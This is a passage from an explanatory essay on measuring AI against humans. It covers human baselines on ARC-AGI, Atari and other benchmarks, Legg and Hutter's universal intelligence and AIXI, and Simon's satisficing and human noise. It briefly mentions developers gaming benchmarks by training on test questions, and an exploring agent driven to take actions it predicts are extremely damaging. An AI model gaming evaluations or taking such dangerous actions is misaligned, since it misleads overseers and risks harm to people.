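### One person's 98% and a crowd's 64%

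On ARC-AGI-1, the leaderboard's human score of 98% is one person's result. Two people tried the 100 private puzzles. One scored 97% and the other 98%, and between them they solved all 100. Under a composite rule that requires only one solver per puzzle, the human score would have been 100%. Under ARC-AGI-2's rule, which requires two, it would have been 95%, because both people solved the same 95 puzzles.

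Chollet and colleagues say that people could often solve the older ARC puzzles almost instantly, whereas all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles need deliberate thought. Participants took 2.7 minutes on average, about half the time that *ARC-AGI-3* later reported. Judged by the two human scores alone, however, ARC-AGI-2 could seem slightly easier for people, and ARC Prize (2025) said when it launched the benchmark that it kept "the same relative ease for humans".

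A much larger group scored far below 98% on ARC-AGI-1. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Most participants received five puzzles, with three attempts at each and no time limit. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, they solved an average of 47.8% on the first attempt, 60.2% within two attempts and 64.2% within three. Although only about ten people tried each puzzle, 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person, almost 35 points above the three-attempt average.

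The human average also depends on which puzzles are used. It was 76.2% on the public training puzzles, which are easier. An earlier study found 83.8%, but it used only 40 of those puzzles.

Dropouts make the averages less certain. Of the 946 people who received evaluation puzzles, 242 didn't finish. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average would be 55.9% if the dropouts had failed everything they left undone, and 68.9% if they had solved it all. Both assumptions are extreme, so the true average is probably between those two figures.

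Since machines get two attempts, the crowd's 60.2% is a better comparison than its 64.2%. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, above the crowd's average but well below the leaderboard's 98%. The comparison is rough because o3 was tested on a different set of puzzles, which the public couldn't see. Chollet and colleagues say the private puzzles have generally proved harder than the public ones, so the crowd might have done worse on the private set.

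| Human figure | Puzzles | Whose performance it is |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | ARC-AGI-1, private | The better of two people |
| 60% | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | The average crowd worker, with two attempts |
| 99% | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | A composite of about ten crowd workers per puzzle |
| 100% | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | A composite that needs two solvers per puzzle |
| 62% | ARC-AGI-2, all those tested | The average over all attempts |
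| About 53% or lower | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | An estimate of the average tester |

### Atari games and world records

A similar disagreement arose over video games. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, about a system that learned 49 games for the Atari 2600 console from the screen and the score. They put the games on one scale with a human-normalized score:

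normalized score = (machine − random play) / (human − random play)

Random play gets 0% and the human, a single professional games tester, gets 100%. The system scored more than 75% on 29 of the 49 games, and later systems did much better, which led to claims of superhuman play.

In 2019, Marin Toromanoff, Emilie Wirbel and Fabien Moutarde compared agents with human world records instead, and argued that the earlier claims might be wrong. The choice of baseline can change a score greatly. Suppose random play earns 100 points in a game, the tester 1,100, the record holder 10,100 and the machine 1,600. The machine's normalized score is 150% against the tester and 15% against the record.

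Both baselines are valid, but they support different claims. Beating one tester shows that a machine plays better than one person who had to learn dozens of games, while a record holder may have practised a single game for years. Different people hold the records, so a machine could fall short of every record and still be a better all-round player than anyone alive.

### The best of a few experts

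*TasteVal* is a recent benchmark with a deliberately high human standard. It measures how well a person or model designs machine-learning experiments and learns from the results. Each participant proposes experiments, and the same separate AI writes the code and runs them for everyone. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor.

For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks. Before starting, the experts did 4 to 16 hours of paid background reading. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best attempt at each task became its baseline, so the overall human standard combines eight attempts by up to eight people.

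Models receive a "compute multiplier". If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably did better than even this composite. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.6, but its interval runs from 0.77 to 3.02, so it is unclear whether it did better than the experts.

The comparison favours the humans in one way, because their result on each task is the best of about three attempts, whereas a model's result is an average over six. On the invented test from the previous section, where skilled adults average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the best of three chosen at random would score about 113 on average, the best of ten about 123 and the best of a hundred about 138. "The best expert" is therefore a vague standard unless researchers say how many experts they tried,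 and about three per task is too few to represent the best in a field.

Other design choices also affect the result. Everyone had the same computing time, but budgets differed. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while a human attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary, so the model might have done even better with equal money. The multiplier also rewards speed more than quality. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured how far each final result improved on a weak starting solution, Opus 5.5's improvement was only 1.14 times the experts'.

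The tasks also came with quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of that drop, and the experts the model was compared with had been able to see their scores.

### Testing conditions can matter as much as the people

Experts can also seem less capable than they are if a test takes away resources they normally use. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them search for information or consult colleagues. Their average reflects how well generalists diagnose exceptionally hard cases from memory, so it is a poor guide to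 how well doctors perform in practice.

The time limit can determine whether humans or AI agents score higher. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

Sometimes researchers assume a human baseline without testing anyone. In their chart of human and machine results, Margondai and colleagues set the baseline at 100% for a benchmark of simulated office work and another of household chores, reasoning that people routinely do such tasks. But people make mistakes in office work, so a measured baseline could well be lower.

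*HumanVQA* directly measures the effect of test conditions. It tested 153 people using 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks. Participants saw an image either for 80 milliseconds, barely long enough to take in the general scene, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after seeing the image or both before and after.

People answered 67% of questions correctly when they had a glimpse and then read the question, and 81% when they read the question first and took their time. Of 20 AI models, 13 did better than people in the first case but only six in the second. Answer format had a similarly large effect, with human accuracy falling by 16 to 21 points when the researchers replaced two-option questions with the original versions, most of which had more options.

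The largest gap was on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images. Its designers had reported a human accuracy of 98.95%, but people in the new study reached at most 60.6%, and guessing between two options would give 50%. The participants couldn't zoom in, and the images were at most 6.7 inches wide, so many of the details were probably too small to see. Each figure may be accurate under its own test conditions.

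### What a report should say about its human baseline

Readers can't interpret such differences if a report leaves out the conditions. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that most claims comparing machines with people need better evidence. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* lists some of the problems they documented: small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no statement of how uncertain the results were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the review for another problem: some reports call a model "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were.

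The *HumanVQA* audit found that 28 of the 101 reports gave a human score without stating how many people took part.

A human baseline from a small sample is imprecise. If six out of ten people solve a puzzle, the share of the wider population who can solve it could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. Averaging over many puzzles reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't correct for an unusual sample, such as ten people who all work in the researchers' laboratory.

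Pay can affect the result too. The crowd workers in *H-ARC* received $10 plus a possible bonus of $1, so they had little financial reason to spend an extra ten minutes on a hard puzzle. Neither this study nor the ARC-AGI-2 study shows how well its participants would have done with a strong incentive to persist.

Wei and colleagues give recommendations and a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. McCaslin and colleagues turn similar concerns into requirements for reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A report should describe the participants, how researchers recruited them, and what researchers did to get their best performance. It should also give the participants' results and explain how their test differed from the machine's. A report with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

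These requirements cover only reporting. A report could meet all of them and still have a poor baseline, but readers could see why it was poor.

### A scale based on the world's population

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* proposes a more ambitious solution. It would rate each question by the share of all living people who would answer it correctly. If that share is *p*, the question's level is

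*L* = −log(*p*) / log(*B*)

where *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. Researchers could then say that a machine handles questions that one person in a thousand can answer, whichever benchmark the questions came from.

Nobody has given a test to a representative sample of humanity, so the method uses language models to estimate *p*. The researchers collected questions and human results from five sources, including international school tests and a large British health study. In one question from PISA, a test for 15-year-olds, 19% of pupils correctly worked out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The researchers give a language model the question, the 19% success rate and a description of the pupils. The model estimates what percentage of people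 worldwide would succeed, taking into account age, illness, access to schooling and how much mathematics adults forget. If its estimate were 5%, the question would be at level 1.3.

A language model also rates how much each question demands of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, on scales from 0 to 5 or more. The researchers checked whether each step up a scale makes questions about ten times as hard for people, as originally assumed, and found that the steps vary widely. One step divides the estimated success rate by about 32 for "volume", which reflects how long a task takes, by about 5 for knowledge, and by about 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Reaching level 4 is therefore much rarer on some scales than on others, and a profile that treats the levels as equal would be misleading. The individual figures are uncertain, though. On questions about understanding other people, success even seemed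 to rise with rated difficulty, probably because there were too few hard examples.

No one can check the estimates for the whole world, which is their main weakness. The researchers instead tested how well language models could predict the results of everyone who took a test from the results of a subgroup, such as younger people. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup.

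The models didn't clearly improve on the simple assumption on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. Their average errors were 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 for the assumption. They were worse at ranking the questions by difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.66, compared with 0.79. In a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, the predictions correlated moderately with the real results, at about 0.59. In another group, which included Singapore, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was close to zero. This is a serious problem for a method meant to represent the whole world, because most of the world is culturally distant from the United States and England.

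The choice of population is also debatable. "Everyone alive" includes babies and people with dementia, and the paper acknowledges that this could make human level easier for a machine to reach than if the baseline were healthy, educated adults. The researchers reply that the population only fixes the units, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for temperature. Once the scale exists, anyone can place a particular group, such as nurses or 15-year-olds, on it.

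The scale has the same composite problem as DeepMind's percentiles. Few people do well at everything, so far fewer people would match a machine at level 2 in both physics and history than either level alone suggests.

The scale also works only if at least one person can succeed. With a base of 10, a question that only one living person could answer would be at about level 9.9. A question that nobody can answer has no finite level, so the scale can't measure how far a machine exceeds the best person or how close it is to the best possible answer.

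## What would perfectly intelligent behaviour be?

Theoretical definitions of intelligence start from the best behaviour possible for any agent, rather than from human success rates. The best-known one is in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Marcus Hutter had already developed a mathematical theory of an ideal agent. He and Shane Legg distilled dozens of informal definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed each part of it mathematically.

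### Universal intelligence

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person at a keyboard. Its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Its action is the guess, its observation is the result, and its reward is $1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and may change its guess. Chess, exams and paid jobs fit the same format once someone specifies the rewards.

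The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- μ is an environment. The sum covers every computable environment, meaning every one that a computer program could simulate. An environment can involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the odds.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. No environment may give more than 1 in total.
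- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Chollet's formula for learning efficiency uses the same kind of quantity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same first four numbers but continues with 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it follows from a simpler rule. The weights similarly favour agents that expect simple rules.

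Breadth also counts. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it does nothing useful outside chess and chess is only one fairly complex environment among many. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

### A worked example with two environments

Suppose only two environments exist, one with a complexity of 3 bits and the other with a complexity of 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024, so the first counts 128 times as much as the second.

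| | Reward in the first environment | Reward in the second environment | Score | Score if the complexities are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.001 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| Perfect agent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.126 | 0.126 |

Agent A's score is 0.9 × 1/8 + 0 × 1/1,024, or about 0.113. Agent B's is 0.5 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/1,024, or about 0.063. Agent A wins, although Agent B has the higher plain average, 0.75 against Agent A's 0.45. If the first environment had a complexity of 10 bits and the second 3, Agent B would win by a wider margin. Both agents would behave exactly as before, so the ranking depends entirely on which environment counts as simple.

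### AIXI, the ideal agent

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, has the highest possible universal intelligence. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It begins by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable.
2. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the probability of the others.
3. For every available action, it works out the total future reward it can expect, averaged over all the environments that are still possible and assuming that it also chooses its later actions in the best way.
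4. It takes the action with the highest expected total.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) expresses this compactly. If *w*(ν) is the initial probability of environment ν, the agent's overall expectation is the mixture

ξ = Σ *w*(ν) × ν

and AIXI is the policy that does best in ξ. It needs no separate instruction to explore. As *From AGI to ASI* explains, AIXI tries something unfamiliar when it expects the information to earn more reward later, and stops when it doesn't.

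A perfect agent can still fail. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or no?" each time. The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. After a few rounds, any intelligent player says yes every time, but in the 13th round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all the weighted environments, but another agent may do better in a particular environment.

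### Why nobody can use the ideal directly

Universal intelligence and AIXI are incomputable because both depend on Kolmogorov complexity. As with Chollet's formula, the obstacle is that no general procedure can always find the shortest program. Proving that a program is the shortest that does a job requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling which will eventually finish.

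Knowing all the complexities still wouldn't make AIXI practical, because it considers every possible future. An agent with ten available actions has 10²⁰ ways to choose its next 20 moves, not counting the environment's possible responses.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Developers who train a model on a benchmark's questions exploit the same weakness. This is a good defence of having an ideal, but researchers still need some way to estimate how close a real system is to it.

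### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language (the "reference machine" in the theory). An environment that takes three bits to describe in one language may take ten in another, so a different language could reverse the ranking in the two-environment example.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem and pointed out that any such language can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the language changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits. But each extra bit halves the weight, so a difference of only ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expected switching between simple reference machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents.

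Eight years later, Hutter helped prove how large the difference can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as "do nothing", and construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but never gives a reward again once the agent breaks it.

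An AIXI that uses this machine is nearly certain from the start that breaking the rule would be disastrous. It never discovers its mistake, because an environment that punishes disobedience looks the same as a harmless one to an agent that always obeys. If the agent is 99% sure of the punishment, it can expect at most 1% of the maximum reward from disobeying, so it obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. It could get stuck following a rule that predicts only a third of the digits in a binary sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half right.

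An AIXI that uses one reference machine can score close to the minimum when a different machine sets the weights. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some reference machine.

Another way to define an ideal agent is Pareto optimality, which avoids weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this standard. Leike and Hutter later proved that every other agent does too, even one that always presses the same button. If a rival would act differently from a given agent, some computable environment gives full reward for the agent's choice and nothing for the rival's, so the rival can't do at least as well everywhere.

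Leike and Hutter call these reference machines unnatural, but excluding them requires a definition of "natural", and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Requiring that a machine can run an ordinary machine's programs with little translation would not exclude them all. In the example where the agent expects at most 1% of the maximum reward if it disobeys, the rigged machine needs only about seven extra bits to run those programs. The requirement also leaves open which machine counts as ordinary. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a chosen reference machine.

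Researchers had also hoped that AIXI would eventually learn to act optimally in any computable environment, whatever its initial expectations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad reference machine can prevent this, and that extra exploration can help. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible environment at random, according to its probability, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. But exploration can be harmful. Leike and Hutter describe an explorer that approaches optimal behaviour on average over time, but has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

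### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version of the "no free lunch" theorem. They showed that if every possible problem counts equally, all methods of searching for good solutions perform equally well on average, provided they never try the same solution twice. Similar theorems apply to learning from examples.

Suppose that an agent has seen the digits 1, 1, 1 and has to predict the next one, which is either 0 or 1. If all sequences of four digits are equally likely, then 1110 is as likely as 1111. Either prediction is right half the time, and no method can do better, because the digits seen so far give no information about the next.

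Some critics have concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply, because they give simpler environments more weight instead of weighting all environments equally. Suppose that the shortest program for 1111 is 3 bits long and the shortest for 1110 is 6 bits. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/64, which makes 1111 eight times as likely, so an agent that has seen 111 and predicts 1 is right 89% of the time.

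So the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that outperforms people at everything people care about. It averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern, whereas the problems people face usually have some. But it does mean that no learner can be better than others without some assumption about which problems it will meet. *On the Measure of Intelligence* accounts for this by specifying the assumptions about objects, numbers and goals that its puzzles allow.

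*The Relativity of AGI* applies the same reasoning to definitions of AGI. A definition that requires a system to solve every problem includes problems that no program can solve. If the definition covers only some problems, whether a system qualifies depends largely on which ones are chosen. The paper concludes that every definition of AGI depends on how often different tasks occur. This is a strong objection to calling a system "general" without specifying the tasks, but not to calling it general over a stated and very broad range of them.

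### Attempts at a practical test

The first attempt, the C-test, predates the definition. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced it in 1998, and it asks people or machines to complete series of letters. An easier series is "a, d, g, j", which continues with m. A harder one is "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which continues with g because it interleaves two series, one moving forwards through the alphabet and the other backwards.

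The C-test rates each question using a measure of complexity that a program can calculate. Leonid Levin's measure adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time, so a short program that runs for a very long time does not count as simple. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave sensible results for people. Their main criticism is that test-takers only observe and never act, so the test leaves out skills such as exploration.

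Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive "anytime" test in 2010, which they hoped to use on machines, people and other animals. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) describes the aim as finding the test-taker's level quickly, then refining the estimate for as long as the test continues. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) examines whether prototypes could place people and AI programs on the same scale.

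In one version, the test-taker moved around a small world of three, six or nine states, with rewards and punishments that followed a fixed path. People did no better than Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that the prototype doesn't measure intelligence properly. That is reasonable, since Q-learning alone can't do most of what people can. But it relies on a prior judgement that people are more intelligent, so a supposedly neutral test was itself judged partly by how humans did on it.

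Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the formula. They generated random programs in a language with only eight symbols and used each one as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, which gives simple environments more weight without anyone having to calculate their complexity. They discarded programs that ran too long and ran each remaining program twice, the second time with rewards and punishments reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

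Most agents faced 10,000 such programs. With 100,000 moves per program, the agents ranked as the researchers expected. From worst to best, they were the random agent, one that only tracked the average reward of each action, three increasingly capable versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. However, MC-AIXI learned slowly and did relatively worse when it had fewer moves. Small changes to the reference machine, such as using more symbols, made little difference.

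These findings suggest that a simple reference machine can give sensible results even though rigged ones exist. The evidence is limited because Legg and Veness tried only one basic language and fairly simple agents. They also tested no people. At one move per second, a person would need about 28 hours to make 100,000 moves in a single environment, and many of the longer programs seemed incomprehensible even to the researchers.

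*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) returns to completing series, but uses a language model as the reference machine. One question lists Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. The rule is to go clockwise around the Mediterranean, which is short in English but would be very long in a language with no knowledge of geography. A question's difficulty is calculated from hints that get a small model to continue the series correctly. Each hint's information content in bits is added to the logarithm of how much text the model generates in working out the answer, and the lowest total is the difficulty. If the model needs no hint, as with the odd numbers, only the logarithm counts. Each extra bit of difficulty represents a doubling of the search effort.

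Of 151 candidate questions, 51 passed all the checks with the main reference model, Qwen3-14B. Twelve other models then took the test. For two of them, the table shows where the fitted success-rate curve fell to two-thirds and then to one-third.

| Reference model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 129 and 190 bits | 69 and 105 bits |
| Phi-4 | 125 and 178 bits | 59 and 97 bits |
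| Qwen3-8B | 194 and 283 bits | 88 and 153 bits |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores highest in every row, but its figures depend heavily on the reference model. The 283-bit figure is also an extrapolation, since Qwen3-8B's hardest certified question was 190 bits. With Qwen3-14B, the hardest was 380 bits, so the test can include questions well beyond what current models can reliably answer. No people took the test, so there is no human score.

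Some researchers shorten the sum. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies energy efficiency, replaces it with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. The result is easy to calculate, but it is an ordinary benchmark whose tasks and weights someone has to choose. *A Definition of AGI* makes the same kind of choice by giving ten abilities ten points each.

### Ideals for agents with limits

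AIXI has unlimited time to think, so it may be the wrong ideal for any agent that doesn't. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard called bounded optimality. Instead of the best possible action, it looks for the best program that a given machine can run:

best program = the program *p* on machine *M* with the highest V(*p*, *M*, *E*)

Here *E* is the set of environments the machine will face, and V is how well it does in them when it runs *p*, counting any loss from being slow.

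Suppose a delivery company needs a route within one second. One program finds the shortest route, 100 km, but takes ten seconds. Another finds a 104 km route in half a second. If these are the only programs available, the second is bounded optimal, because the first program's route arrives too late to be useful. On a computer 20 times as fast, the first program would take half a second and become the better choice.

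Unlike AIXI, this standard can always be met in principle, because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs and at least one of them must be the best. Finding that program can be extremely difficult, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard, which a program meets if it would match the best one when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. Bounded optimality still depends on the choice of environments, so it doesn't solve the problem of weights. It also doesn't set a level of ability, since a pocket calculator could run the best possible program for its chip and still do nothing but arithmetic.

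Pei Wang, another AI researcher, defined intelligence in 1995 as a system's ability "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition Legg and Hutter quote. In Wang's work, a system has insufficient resources if its computing power is fixed while new problems can arrive at any time, each with its own deadline. It has insufficient knowledge if future experience may contradict what it has learned. Such a system can make mistakes and still be intelligent, provided that it makes good use of its experience in the time it has. AIXI lacks knowledge at first but never lacks resources, so it does not fit Wang's definition.

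Legg and Hutter reject including resource limits in the definition of intelligence as either superfluous or wrong. If every real agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They also argue that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

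The rat example is a good objection to dividing ability by brain size, but bounded optimality doesn't do that. It concerns whether an agent could have done better with the resources it had. Universal intelligence measures how much the agent achieves, which is more relevant when comparing a machine's results with a person's. Bounded optimality is more useful for judging whether a mistake shows poor thinking or only a shortage of time, and resource rationality, covered in a later section, applies it to people.

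AIXI is also unrealistic in that it stands outside the world it acts in. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) notes that the theory assumes a perfect memory and an agent that can't modify itself. It mentions an alternative by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is part of its environment. AIXI also can't consider a world that contains another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and AIXI isn't computable. Recent versions of the theory address this but are still far from practical.

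### Where a person would stand

Nobody has calculated a person's universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments, but were unsure about more complex ones. Much of the human brain specializes in processing what people see, hear and feel, and most computable environments are very different from that. They suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Prototypes of the anytime test later gave a similar result for small artificial worlds.

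A calculation would first require deciding which person to measure. AIXI starts with only a preference for simplicity, while an adult has decades of experience. *From AGI to ASI* points out that the fair comparison for a trained language model is an AIXI that has learned from the same data. The same reasoning would apply to an educated adult, but nobody has a record of everything an adult has seen and heard.

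The person's score would also depend on the reference machine. If a program could in principle imitate a person's behaviour, Leike and Hutter's results imply that the person would score close to the maximum under some reference machine. A machine that resembled the real world, as Legg and Veness suggest, would give a more meaningful score, but someone would have to build it and decide which features of the world to include.

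*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the measure only to argue that intelligence forms a continuum with AIXI at the top. It defines AGI separately, by comparison with the median person, and doesn't try to work out what people would score on the measure. Once someone has chosen a reference machine, the theory ranks agents from worse to better, but it doesn't specify which score counts as human-level. It also gives no reason to require optimal performance of a human-level machine, since neither people nor any machine that runs a program can be AIXI.

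## Is human thinking noisy and content with good enough?

Economists described an ideal agent, "economic man", long before AIXI. Economic man knows every available option and its possible consequences, ranks all the outcomes consistently, and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people do, or could do, these calculations in any choice of real complexity.

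In the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. Simon thought that players look for a good move rather than the best one. They pick a promising move, check the opponent's possible replies, and drop the move if one of the replies spoils it. In two positions that Simon worked through, this left fewer than 100 sequences to examine.

### Stopping at the first acceptable option

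In this procedure, the person has an aspiration level, the lowest result they will accept. They look at options one at a time and take the first that reaches it. If acceptable options are easy to find, the aspiration level rises. If they are scarce, the level falls or the person searches more widely. Simon expected persistent people to widen the search before lowering their standards. In a second paper, published in 1956, he named this behaviour satisficing.

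In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house considers $15,000 acceptable. To see how much stopping early costs the seller, suppose one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and each week of waiting costs $200. All of these numbers except the $15,000 are invented.

| Seller's rule | Average number of offers | Average price | Cost of waiting | Left after costs |
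|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer | 1 | $15,000 | $200 | $14,800 |
| Take the first offer of at least $15,000 | 2 | $17,500 | $400 | $17,100 |
| Take the first offer of at least $18,000 | 5 | $19,000 | $1,000 | $18,000 |
| Collect 20 offers and take the highest | 20 | $19,524 | $4,000 | $15,524 |

The exhaustive search gets the highest price but leaves the seller $1,576 worse off than the satisficing rule, even if every buyer is willing to wait. The best threshold is $18,000, because there the expected gain from one more offer, (20,000 − 18,000)² / 20,000, equals the $200 cost of getting it. The seller who guessed a threshold of $15,000 still gets 95% of the best possible result.

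Simon worked out in an appendix how a seller could set the best price with the cost of waiting included. He pointed out that the seller would need nearly complete information about the chances of every future offer. A real seller starts high, watches what comes in and adjusts, without calculating any probabilities. Simon's central claim was that people generally don't know what they would give up by searching further, so they can't work out the best time to stop.

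How well this works depends on the environment. The 1956 paper describes a hypothetical simple creature that searches for scattered food and can survive almost indefinitely with limited eyesight, a small store of energy and no ability to compare all its options. *Models of Environment* (Miłkowski, 2016) calls the structure of the environment one of the most important factors in Simon's theory. The seller with a $15,000 threshold does well in the example above, but in a town where nobody offers more than $14,000, the seller would never sell without lowering it.

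Simon admitted to relying on "casual empiricism" rather than experiments. *Search and Satisficing* (2011), by the economists Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin, provided better evidence. Participants chose among sums of money written as long strings of additions and subtractions, so working out each option's value took effort. They could switch options at any time, and the researchers recorded every switch. Most participants searched one option at a time and stopped once they found a large enough sum, often missing the largest. The sum they considered large enough changed with the conditions, as Simon had predicted.

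### Noise and bias

Satisficing explains why people may settle for less than the best option, but not why the same person may choose differently when given the same options again. This variation is noise, whereas bias is error that is consistently in one direction.

Suppose that someone estimates the length of a 100 km journey on four occasions and says 106, 114, 108 and 112 km. The average is 110 km, so the bias is 10 km. The scatter around that average is the noise. The two combine in a simple way:

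average squared error = bias² + variance of the noise

Here the average squared error is 110, with 100 from bias and 10 from noise. Averaging many estimates removes most of the noise but none of the bias.

People's choices are often noisy even when they have all the information they need. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people chose between two gambles with the odds and prizes written out. When the gambles were about equally good, people reversed their choice roughly 25% of the time when they saw the same pair again. When one gamble was plainly better, reversals fell to between 2% and 6% in two studies. Occasional wrong button presses alone would produce the same reversal rate for both kinds of pair.

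### The same experts on the same cases

Training reduces noise but doesn't remove it. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 professional examiners after about seven months. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of fingerprints they had judged before, without being told that the pairs were repeats. Each pair had one print of the kind left at a crime scene and one taken from a known person. Examiners could decide that the prints came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the comparison was inconclusive.

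The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive", so outright reversals were much rarer than changes overall. Many of the changes concerned borderline prints.

The errors contain both bias and noise. On the first test, these examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of the matching pairs. When they examined those pairs again, they repeated 30% of the errors. They would have repeated about 9% if every matching pair had been equally likely to mislead them, and all of them if their errors had been entirely consistent. Some pairs evidently were misleading, but for most of the wrongly excluded pairs, the same examiner gave a different answer the second time.

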